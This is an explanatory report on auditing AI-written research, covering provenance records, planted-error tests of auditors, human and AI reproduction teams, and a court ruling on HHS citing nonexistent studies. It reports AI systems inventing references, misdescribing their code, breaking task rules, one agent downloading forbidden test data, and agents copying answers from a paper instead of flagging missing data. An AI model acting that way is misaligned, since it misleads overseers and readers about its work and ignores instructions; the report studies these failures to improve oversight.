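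Coverage is 8/10, or 80%. With a threshold of 0.5, nine of the twelve citations pass, so soundness is 75%. With a threshold of 0.7, only seven pass and soundness falls to 58%, although the report hasn't changed. Two reports are therefore comparable only if the auditor used the same threshold and scoring method for both.

Both measures also give every claim equal weight. A minister deciding whether to expand the scheme would care most about claim 10, which has no source. An auditor should list the claims that the recommendation depends on and report the results for those claims separately.

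Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicting pairs of sources that a report mentions. Suppose one source says the scheme's effect fades within a year and three others say it lasts, while two more sources disagree about the cost. That makes four conflicting pairs, three about duration and one about cost. If the report mentions only the dispute over cost, it scores 1/4, or 25%.

An agent can raise this score by retrieving fewer sources. If it had missed the source that says the effect fades, only the pair about cost would remain, and the same report would score 100%. The measure covers only conflicts among the sources the agent found, so a high score means little without evidence that the search was thorough.

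Measuring audit effort requires timing experts as they check a sample of claims, so it can't be calculated from the table alone. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the sources and steps behind each claim as a quick substitute, but a one-page table and a 300-page evaluation would each count as one source, even though the evaluation would take longer to check.

The proposal needs more development before a ministry could write it into a contract. Rasheed and colleagues haven't scored a real system, and they explain one soundness score of 0.25 in two ways. They attribute it to one valid citation out of four in a caption, but to one traceable claim out of four in the text, even though the example has only three claims. A system also fails their test if a reviewer has to rerun its experiments. That seems too strict for policy statistics, where rerunning a regression may take seconds and gives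 better evidence than any description of it.

### How ScientistOne keeps a chain of evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that records its evidence before it writes a paper. Every claim must have a recorded chain back to its evidence. A citation must lead to a real work that is consistent with the paper's description of it, a number must lead to a saved output, and a description of a method must lead to the code. A conclusion must follow from these kinds of claims.

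The system retrieves papers from a scholarly database and reads up to 100 of them in full. It then writes and tests programs, which a separate evaluator scores. The evaluator's raw outputs go into a read-only record, according to *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a later account of the system under a new name.

Next, the system drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a line in the log, a score file, a reference or a test result. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score matches the best recorded run. A language model looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and the system rewrites or drops claims that fail. The system writes the full text only after these checks. A second checker then compares each number in the text with its log line and each citation with the abstract of the cited work.

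The checker found a match for 627 of 639 numerical claims, or 98%. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", which the checker had treated as a result. But it accepted differences of up to 5%, so an employment effect of 4.2 points in the text would have matched 4.4 in the log. It also passed vague praise such as "near-optimal", which has no number to compare, so "highly cost-effective" could also pass in a policy report.

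The system removes all the tags from the finished paper, so readers benefit from the checks but can't trace each claim to its evidence unless the developers also release the tagged draft and the files it points to.

### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also audited papers by ScientistOne and four other systems, all running on the same Gemini model. Each system wrote 15 papers on computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud regions. Meng's team reran the code to check each paper's main score, looked for programs that broke the task's rules, searched for every reference, and compared the method each paper described with its code.

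| System | Main score reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

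The counts of invented references are the best evidence that early records help. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist v2 retrieve references from a database before they write, and neither invented any. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher rely on the model's memory. DeepScientist invented 21% of its references, and AI-Researcher invented 9%.

Other errors arose where a system lost the link between its code and its text. One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, which came from a different version of the program than the one it submitted. The submitted program scored 22.79. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its papers in separate stages, and the writing stage has no access to how the program works. One of its papers gave a score within 3% of the rerun's score but described an algorithm that the code didn't contain.

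The developers designed the audit around the standard their own system was built to meet, and they adapted the competing systems to tasks those systems weren't made for. They attribute most of The AI Scientist v2's rule violations to that mismatch. People confirmed the failures found in the first three checks but reviewed only a sample of the comparisons between method and code. Nobody measured how many failures the audit missed, and for references, the audit checked only whether the cited work exists.

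The audit missed at least one violation in ScientistOne's own results. A ScientistOne program used the same trick as the AI-Researcher program that broke the rules, but the audit counted it as clean because only one of five LLM judges flagged it. In another case, ScientistOne described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and Pfister use the same phrase as an example of how the competing systems exaggerate.

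### Planted errors in three systems' records

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues tested records more directly in *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026). They gave the same auditor the records of three systems that had worked on the same astronomy problem, classifying stars whose brightness varies. The systems were their own DiscoveryAgent, Edison Scientific's Kosmos, and a coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue.

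DiscoveryAgent saves a file for every step, containing the request, the result and the state of the agents' conversations. It also saves labelled snapshots of the code and data, so an auditor can see what was on disk at each point. Kosmos supplied 50 bundles of notebooks and transcripts, and the coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and outputs.

The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and falsified 25 of them. They repeated this five times with different selections. The eight kinds of planted error included changed numbers, inflated effects, deleted caveats and invented validation. The auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

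The researchers scored the auditor with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor scored 0.965 out of a maximum of 1. It scored lower with Kosmos's records and with the coding agent's. Without any records, it scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's report, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's.

An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, while one that flagged only five, four of them correctly, would have scored about 0.27. The low scores therefore probably mean that the tested auditor often answered "uncertain" when it had only the report, which is the right answer if the evidence is missing.

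The errors that the auditor missed show why the organisation of a record matters. In Kosmos's report, the researchers changed the figure for the coverage of one type of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to grade it. All three audits that could have caught the deletion missed it, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

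Queen and colleagues tested their own system, DiscoveryAgent, and chose both the task and the kinds of error. To check whether the errors planted in DiscoveryAgent's report were easier to find, they used difficulty ratings from language models, made without information about which system a claim came from. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after they adjusted for these ratings. An independent team should repeat the test on policy reports.

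As with the judge that Luo and colleagues tested, false alarms would matter more in an ordinary report, which has fewer errors. An auditor that missed 3.5% of false claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of true ones would score 0.965 on this test, but in a report with two false claims out of 50, about half its flags would be wrong.

A small study of human reviewers gives weaker evidence. Four reviewers who could question an audit agent about the records found an average of 3.5 of 36 planted errors in an hour, missing about 90%. Four others who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. But the second group couldn't use any AI tools, so the difference may come from the AI help rather than the records.

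The records also helped the team undo a mistake. While building a model of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The team restored the snapshot from before that round, blocked the website and reran the later rounds. Without the snapshots, they might have had to discard the whole project.

### Complete records of bad evidence

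A report can score well on every measure and still rely on poor sources. Each claim could have a complete path to a supporting passage even if the ministry's agent had read only evaluations that the training company paid for.

A claim can also cite sound data that don't support it. When an economist used DiscoveryAgent to study home insurance in Florida, the system found that the median premium had risen from $1,400 in 2018 to $2,200 in 2023. But it kept trying to explain causes with data that could only describe trends, and the economist had to correct it between rounds. A link from the claim "hurricanes raised premiums" to the premium data would lead to real numbers that don't establish the cause.

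A provenance record that also lists dropped sources, with the reasons, would show an auditor that the agent had rejected three critical evaluations, for example, but not which studies it never found. To find those, someone has to run a separate search and compare the results with the record.

### Records that the agent writes itself

An agent that misdescribes its work in a report can also misdescribe it in the provenance record. It may label a link "supports" because it misread the source, or invent a sensible reason for a choice after making it. Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs aren't enough because they don't show why an agent drew a conclusion. But the reasoning steps they want to store could also be wrong, and a neat graph may make a reader less likely to check them.

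The remedy, as with execution logs, is to have other software write the record and prevent the agent from editing it. ScientistOne's read-only evaluator outputs work this way: the agent chooses which line to cite but can't change the number on it. The software can also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the client during the run. If the log that the auditor later receives has a different hash, someone has changed it.

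The auditor shouldn't be able to alter the evidence either. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents can read the original files, and they save the results of any analysis they rerun in a separate folder. PROV lets a record include its own provenance, so an auditor can see whether the research agent, the software around it or a person wrote each part of the record.

An external log can show that the agent opened the evaluation at 14:02 and ran a certain command, but not that the agent understood what it read. An auditor should therefore treat the agent's "supports" label as another claim, and have a person or a different model compare the cited passage with the sentence it is meant to support.

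### Sources that change after the agent reads them

W3C warns that it is hard to describe provenance precisely when the source changes, as with the data behind a daily weather report. Policy sources change too. The Australian government has twice replaced Deloitte's welfare report on its website. If an agent had read the report in August 2025 and saved only the web address, a reader who followed the link now would find a different text.

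The excerpt and retrieval time in Rasheed and colleagues' proposal are useful, but an excerpt can mislead. The agent might save the sentence with the 4.2-point gain and leave out the next one, which limits the gain to people under 25. The software should save the whole page or file when the agent reads it, along with its hash. It can also have a public archive such as the Wayback Machine save a copy, which gives readers a version that neither the agent nor its owner controls.

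Public archives often can't copy pages behind paywalls or tables that a database produces on request. For these sources, the record should include the downloaded file and the exact query. If copyright prevents publication, the auditor can inspect the full copy privately while the public sees a short excerpt.

Saved copies also help an auditor tell a mistake from a revision. Suppose the report gives unemployment as 8%, and the statistics office later revises the figure to 8.4%. The saved file would show that the agent copied the number correctly, so the ministry would need to update the report but wouldn't need to look for a fault in the agent's work.

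## Human and AI checkers compared: who finds the errors?

Logs and provenance records help only if whoever reads them notices the errors. In 2024 the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, ran a randomised experiment on whether people, AI or the two together find errors best. The results are in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences has accepted.

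### The Institute for Replication experiment

Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers, ranging from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Thirty-three teams used no AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of the other 35 teams, called "AI-led", could not read the article, the data or the code. They had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

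Each team had seven hours to work on one of 12 published studies in economics, political science or psychology. The team had to reproduce a few results with the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two additional robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the chosen results. Each event also included two studies with coding errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public.

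| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran at least one good extra check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the claim under test, such as a wrongly defined variable. The gap was about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7), adjusted for differences between teams and events.

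That result is less solid than it looks. The number of major errors found varied widely among human-only teams, and those using the statistics program Stata found significantly more than all other groups, so a few very productive teams may account for much of the gap. The share of known errors missed was also only four percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance.

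The average team missed 85% of the known errors. The adjusted differences between the groups imply that even human-only teams missed roughly 78%, compared with about 93% for AI-led teams. AI-led teams did not report significantly more false errors than the others, so their main weakness was overlooking real ones.

An earlier working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), gives the same ranking but puts more emphasis on the difference between the two groups that used AI. It reports that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors than AI-led ones. In the accepted version, the raw gap is 0.5, but after adjustment it shrinks to 0.3 and could be due to chance. The accepted version also adds focus groups, treats the 37% rate as a lower bound on what AI could do alone, and argues that even this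 rate could be useful where nobody can afford a human check.

### Over-reliance and reviewers' time

People with ChatGPT may have missed errors because they relied on it and read the code less carefully, but the experiment did not test this directly. AI-assisted teams that sent fewer prompts tended to find fewer errors, which is evidence against this explanation, although the difference was not significant. Researchers in human-only teams may also have tried harder because the result depended entirely on them.

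In the focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their recorded times were slightly longer on average than those of human-only teams. A review team's own impression is therefore poor evidence that an AI tool saves time. Members of AI-led teams described prompt fatigue and long attempts to debug code that ChatGPT had written.

Checking can also use up time that AI saves elsewhere. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI use over a quarter of that time to check its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira also let groups of agents work on optimisation and physical science for a few weeks, and estimate that fully reviewing the resulting notes, proofs and draft papers would take them months.

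### Newer agents reproduce far more

The 2024 teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested two coding agents from early 2026 on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with the original data and code. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the papers. For Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 36%.

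Apart from ten tasks that were impossible by design, the researchers kept only results that had come out identically in three manual runs. The rates therefore describe how agents perform when the files work. The organisers of the 2024 experiment had also made sure that their files worked, so Claude Code's lead over the 37% rate probably reflects mostly real progress, though the tasks differed. Codex did no better than the AI-led teams by this measure.

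Kohler and colleagues set a harder test by withholding the code. They used 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible, and agents had to rebuild each analysis from a description of its methods. For the three best agents, the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. These figures exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about 18% of the total across all agents tested.

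Neither measure is very strict. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched the sign of 68% of the published coefficients in the sample. Confidence intervals can also be wide. If a paper estimates that a training scheme raised employment by 4.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 8.1, and a rebuilt estimate of 1 point would count as a match. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs of the same agent.

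However, a run took only 8 to 35 minutes and cost about $1 to $8 per paper, where the researchers could measure the cost. By comparison, Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of $365 for reproducing a study at ten leading economics journals.

### Why reproducing a result does not find its errors

An agent that reruns code has a clear goal, and can fix file paths and install missing software until the program prints a table. Someone looking for errors doesn't know whether there are any, and has to work out what the code should have done as well as what it does. Suppose the code for the training scheme counts everyone who skipped the final survey as unemployed. A rerun won't reveal this, so someone has to check how the code treats missing answers.

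Rebuilding an analysis from its description can expose some of these errors, because the new code won't copy the old code's mistakes. Among the mismatches that Kohler and colleagues traced, the most common cause was an imprecise description of methods in the paper. One paper did not explain how its data recorded party affiliation, so one agent assumed that the value 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly assumed 200. An auditor can use such a disagreement to decide where to look. But if a report accurately describes a bad method, the rebuilt analysis will have the same fault.

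Agents also become worse auditors when they can see the expected answer. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time. When the researchers added the published paper to the files, Claude Code recognised only 63% of these cases and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to take the missing numbers from the paper. An auditor should keep the report's results away from the agent that reruns the code, then compare them with the agent's results.

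*REPRO-Bench* (2025) is closer to an audit, because an agent receives the paper, the files and a list of major findings and has to judge how reproducible the study is. The best agent was right only 36.6% of the time. The newer results are higher both because agents have improved since then and because the *REPRO-Bench* task is harder.

### Four economic theory papers with known errors

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested whether AI models can find deep errors in an argument. He chose four papers with errors that he had helped to identify or correct: one by Tirole from 1985, one by Kocherlakota from 1992, one by Miao and Wang from 2018, and one that he and Stachurski published in 2019. He asked each model about the key result, then challenged its answer. The table shows the models' first answers.

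| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole | Proof sound | Result correct | Result correct, proof incomplete |
| Kocherlakota | Proof sound | Proof essentially correct | Found the error and repaired the proof |
| Miao and Wang | Missed the problem | Found the problem | Found the problem |
| Stachurski and Toda | Proof sound | Proof correct | Found gaps in the proof |

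Toda concludes that no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. That is true of Tirole's paper, but ChatGPT's first answer was right about the other three papers. For Miao and Wang, the question pointed to the problem, which was whether their model produces asset bubbles in the usual sense.

Toda gives Tirole's paper the most weight because corrections or critiques of the others had been public for longer, and the models may have seen them in training. The published correction to Tirole's paper appeared in May 2026, the month of the test, although a draft had been online since July 2025. Toda switched off ChatGPT's memory and web search.

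Tirole's proof assumes that the interest rate must settle at its long-run level as dividends become negligible. ChatGPT at first accepted this step. When Toda asked why it followed, ChatGPT agreed that it did not, and after several more prompts it constructed a counterexample different from the published one. It was very good at testing the step once Toda had questioned it, but it had not questioned the step on its own. Models have become much better at mathematics since May, so the test is worth repeating.

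All four papers contained errors, so the experiment can't show how the models would have responded if Toda had challenged a correct proof. A model that concedes when pressed might also agree that a sound argument is flawed. An auditor should challenge the model on some correct passages before treating its concessions as evidence of errors.

Toda still expects a competent person with a model like ChatGPT Pro to outperform a typical referee on economic theory. Ten reviewers or advisers assessed Stachurski and Toda's paper before publication, and their reports gave Toda the impression that none had read the proofs.

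### AI reviewers score AI-written proposals higher

An organisation may want an overall mark for a report as well as a list of its errors. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested whether AI reviewers mark human and AI work alike. For each of eight research projects, a human expert and three AI models wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two AI reviewers scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

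The human reviewers gave both AI-written and human-written plans an average of about 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written plans 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. These AI reviewers scored the AI-written plans more than a point higher for clarity and structure but only about 0.6 to 0.75 higher for the choice of methods, so polished presentation probably explains part of the gap.

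Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but nobody knows which plans were better, and the human reviewers often disagreed. The sample was also small, at eight projects. The preference doesn't always decide the outcome, since the Gemini judge in Project APE's tournament prefers human papers by a wide margin. Still, an organisation that has a model mark an AI-written report out of five should expect the score to be somewhat inflated. Style is less likely to affect the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a table supports a particular sentence.

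### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

Planting errors in a document is the most direct way to measure what a reviewer misses. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, human peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers inserted, and training helped little. AI systems find more in recent tests. The best one that Litvak tested caught 71 of 100 errors, though the worst caught 30. These tests used different papers and errors from the human trials, so they don't prove that AI reviewers are better.

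Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best system, which reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary, caught 71.6% of the errors. It found 85% of those in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. Some of those changes may not have been real errors. When the researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous.

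The type of error matters as much as the number. The errors in Litvak's first set were so obvious that the models caught nearly all of them, and Litvak had to delete text to make the test harder. Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and reporting every measure from one paper, and no system flagged that they were missing. The equivalent in a policy report would be deleting the sentence that says a third of participants dropped out.

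A ministry could test its own review team much as Queen and colleagues tested an auditor with DiscoveryAgent's records. Suppose someone outside the team plants 20 errors in a draft and the team finds 14, or 70%. With only 20 planted errors, the team's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If the team also finds 21 errors that weren't planted, the draft probably contained about 30 of them (21 ÷ 0.7), so about nine remain.

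That estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Litvak suggests making the correction separately for each type of error, but warns that it fails for types that nobody catches. Planted errors could also show how many fabrications FabScore misses. Whoever plants the errors has to keep a list and remove every one before publication.

### Whether a different model family helps

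Using models from several companies helps find more errors. Running the same models again found nothing new for Litvak, but pooling the general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised the total from 71 to 91. Nguyen and colleagues pooled six models and raised the share of errors caught from 71.6% to 83.3%.

The models still miss many of the same errors. Given their individual detection rates, the six models together would have caught more than 99% of the errors if they had missed them independently, but they caught about 83%. Some errors are harder for every model, and models trained on similar data also make similar mistakes.

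Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges were worth only about two independent votes. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When the correlation between judges (r) is about 0.44, nine judges are worth two independent votes, and a thousand would be worth no more than 2.3. Nine approvals from such a panel should therefore reassure a minister much less than nine approvals from people who worked separately.

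Auditing with a model from a different family does not remove the preference for AI-written text. Liu and colleagues found no sign that their AI reviewers favoured plans from their own company's model. Claude and ChatGPT both scored ChatGPT's plans highest. A model from another company can catch errors that the first model missed, but it may favour AI-written prose just as much.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

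People and AI reviewers notice different things. In a study of 70 machine-learning papers, Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers and three AI systems both commented on only about seven paragraphs per paper. Humans wrote 39% of the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its question was new. AI systems wrote most of the comments on specific claims, experiments and formulas. For a policy report, agents could sensibly check every number and citation, while a person who knows the field looks for missing evidence and asks whether the question and method make sense.

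Somebody then has to sort through the AI's comments. Litvak's best system wrote 512 comments on ten papers. That is about 51 per paper, and about seven of those matched planted errors. Many of the others may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. When Nguyen and colleagues put their system online, users disliked 283 comments, and an LLM judge classed 39% of those as false alarms. Pooling comments from several models finds more errors but also leaves more comments to sort through.

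Reviewers can sort an AI checker's comments faster when each comment has to cite evidence. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that has to cite the file behind each judgement, so a reviewer can open the file and decide. The reviewer's check matters because the agent can apply rules too rigidly, for example by failing a study that supplies one script for all its results instead of a separate script for each figure. The agent also agreed poorly with human reviewers on experimental rigour.

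Human reviewers may rely too heavily on the AI's list if they read it first, checking only what is on it. If they write down their own concerns before reading it, the list can add to those concerns without replacing them. None of these studies compared the two orders, but a ministry could do so by giving the same draft, with the same planted errors, to several teams using each order.

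## A US court ruling on a health policy that cited non-existent studies

Lawyers who sue a government have a strong reason to check its sources, and a judge can sometimes act on what they find. In August 2026, in *Hennepin County v. US Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., temporarily blocked a policy on preventing teenage pregnancy. The department (HHS) had supported part of its policy with studies that apparently don't exist. The false citations were only a small part of the case, and Cooper would probably have blocked the policy without them.

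### What HHS changed

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 to fund "medically accurate and age appropriate" projects. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), three-quarters of the grant money (Tier 1) must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the remaining quarter (Tier 2) pays for developing and testing new ones. For 2026 Congress provided $101 million, plus a separate $35 million for abstinence-only education.

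In 2018, federal courts rejected an attempt by HHS to redirect the programme. The department set new conditions in July 2025, but Judge Howell, who sits on the same court as Cooper, struck them down in October as vague and unexplained. On 23 June 2026, HHS published two funding notices that repeated many of those conditions and added others. Grantees had to include abstinence education and teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. They also had to avoid content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors, warn about the health risks of contraception and let parents opt their children out.

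HHS also changed how it would choose grantees. The Tier 1 notice no longer mentioned the expert review that HHS had used to identify proven programmes, and it shortened grants from five years to two. Applicants that had never held a grant received extra points.

Three days later, HHS cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, worth about $68 million. A spokesperson confirmed the number in States Newsroom's *Federal health agency cancels most of its teen pregnancy prevention grants* (2026). The only reason HHS gave in the termination letters was that the projects no longer fitted its priorities, and it didn't accuse grantees of breaking their agreements. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a group that promotes sex education, sued on 14 July.

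### Seven articles about body literacy

Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked up the seven articles HHS cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. HHS attributed three others to journals that never published them, although the listed authors had published similarly titled articles elsewhere. The plaintiffs did not challenge the remaining two, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

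A wrong journal name could be a clerical slip, so the plaintiffs also read the articles that HHS might have meant. Their brief, available from Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group whose lawyers represent them, describes two. One measured rates of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on "adolescent sexual decision-making". The other reviewed how well fertility-awareness methods of family planning work, but HHS had used it to support a claim that girls who learn body literacy are much more likely to remain abstinent. Even with the correct journal names, these citations would not have supported HHS's claims.

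HHS could have found the problem in minutes. Five of the seven references were bad, so an official who looked up two at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones.

### What remains unknown about AI's part

Cooper wrote that citations to studies that don't exist, or don't support the claim, are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The plaintiffs argued that someone had probably used AI to draft the notices. Both inferences are reasonable, because language models that cite from memory often invent references. But neither Cooper nor the plaintiffs pointed to a prompt, a log or an admission, and the opinion includes no explanation from HHS of the citations. Even if a chatbot supplied the references, officials may have written the policy themselves.

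Cooper didn't need to settle who or what had drafted the reasons in the notices, because HHS had published the notices as its own and had to defend those reasons. To judge that defense, a court doesn't need the execution log that an auditor would want.

Some coverage of the ruling contained errors. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes an order Cooper never gave. Crosscheck attributes a summary of the two funding tiers to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but the opinion quotes it from a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. A research agent that relied on these articles could repeat both errors and give a working link for each.

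### What the law asks of an agency

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test in any of four ways:

- It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It ignores an important part of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence before it.
- Its decision is too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion.

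An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider the people who relied on the old policy.

The court examines only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not every lesson had to cover abstinence or body literacy, and that grantees could discuss teenage sex in an age-appropriate way. Cooper thought these limits might be sensible but rejected them as a defence because the notices didn't contain them. For the same reason, HHS presumably couldn't have defended the notices by finding real studies after publication, as Deloitte did for its Australian report.

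A judge who applies this test doesn't decide which policy is best. Cooper stressed that HHS is entitled to its own views on how to reduce teenage pregnancy, and that a court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's.

### How much the false citations mattered

Cooper found several faults in the policy, and only one of them involved the citations.

| Fault | Cooper's reasoning | Did the false citations matter? |
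|---|---|---|
| Vague conditions | HHS didn't define terms such as "gender ideology" or "normalize", so grantees had to guess what it would allow | No |
| Abstinence education for everyone | HHS gave no evidence for requiring it of every grantee, and Congress had funded it separately | No |
| Body literacy for everyone | HHS admitted that teaching standards barely exist, and cited studies that appear not to exist or not to support its claims | Partly |
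| Warnings about contraception | HHS apparently ignored evidence that birth control doesn't cause later infertility | No |
| Ban on "normalizing" teenage sex | Teachers can't run an effective pregnancy prevention programme without discussing sex | No |
| Unexplained changes | HHS didn't give reasons for shortening grants or dropping its expert review | No |

The citations take up one sentence and its supporting note in a 61-page opinion. Even if all seven references had been accurate, HHS would still have had to explain the other faults.

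Real studies would not have fully justified the body literacy requirement either. Tier 1 grantees have to repeat programmes that already work, and the plaintiffs gave evidence that no tested programme both centred on body literacy and met the other new conditions. HHS seemed to accept part of this, because it planned to use Tier 2 to look for effective programmes of this kind. A good study might have justified testing body literacy in some Tier 2 projects, but HHS would still have needed a reason to require it in all of them.

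The opinion is also weak evidence about which programmes work. Cooper wrote that abstinence-only programmes are generally ineffective, but based this on the plaintiffs' declarations, including one from SIECUS, which campaigns on the issue. The government did not rebut them, saying a full discussion of the merits wasn't possible so early in the case. In a footnote, Cooper added that the early record didn't show whether the finding held for particular age groups or communities.

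He also suggested that a fall of about two-thirds in the teen birth rate over two decades was a sign of the programme's success. The programme is only 16 years old, and other changes could have contributed to the fall. None of this weakens the ruling, which concerned whether HHS had explained itself. But a policy report that cited the opinion as proof that the programme reduces pregnancies would give it too much weight.

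### What the injunction blocked

*Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) bars HHS from implementing its 2026 policy until the court makes a final ruling. The order, dated 19 August, covers the two funding notices. HHS can still run the programme, and Cooper suggested that it could reissue the notices under the earlier guidelines.

A preliminary injunction is temporary. To get one, the plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to win, that without it they would suffer harm a later judgment couldn't repair, and that it was fair and in the public interest. Cooper warned that his conclusions could change once the court had the full administrative record, which contains the material behind the agency's decision.

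The 53 cancelled grants stayed cancelled. Cooper thought the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the cancellations, too, were arbitrary, but he wasn't sure his court had the power to reverse them. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims instead, and judges disagree about whether grant agreements like these are contracts. SIECUS had no agreement with HHS, so it had a better chance of avoiding this obstacle, but Cooper didn't consider its losses irreparable.

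News readers could easily have missed the distinction, because the headline of Vohnoutka (2026), *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, suggests that the grants survived. But King County, in Washington state, was studying a health education programme for young men in the legal or child welfare systems, and it expected the money for the study to run out within two months. The county said that three years of data collection would largely go to waste. It had hoped the study would add another proven programme to the list that Tier 1 grantees could use.

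Crosscheck found no notice of appeal against the order on the court's docket at 1 September, and Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 16 September, includes none. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, so HHS could still do so after the list ends. The list does include a new dispute, which began on 2 September when the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the programme's funds.

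### The Make America Healthy Again report

HHS had faced similar criticism in May 2025 over the Make America Healthy Again report, an assessment of the causes of poor health in American children. According to Techdirt, the report cited some studies that nobody could find and misstated the findings of some real ones. The White House called the faults formatting issues, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. Techdirt also reports that a document HHS sent Congress in June 2025 to defend changes to its COVID-19 vaccine advice misrepresented some of the research it cited.

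The evidence of AI use is stronger for the Make America Healthy Again report than for the funding notices, because the report's footnotes contain OpenAI markers. Yet the report led to no comparable court ruling, probably because it made claims and recommendations but did not award money, cancel grants or require anyone to act.

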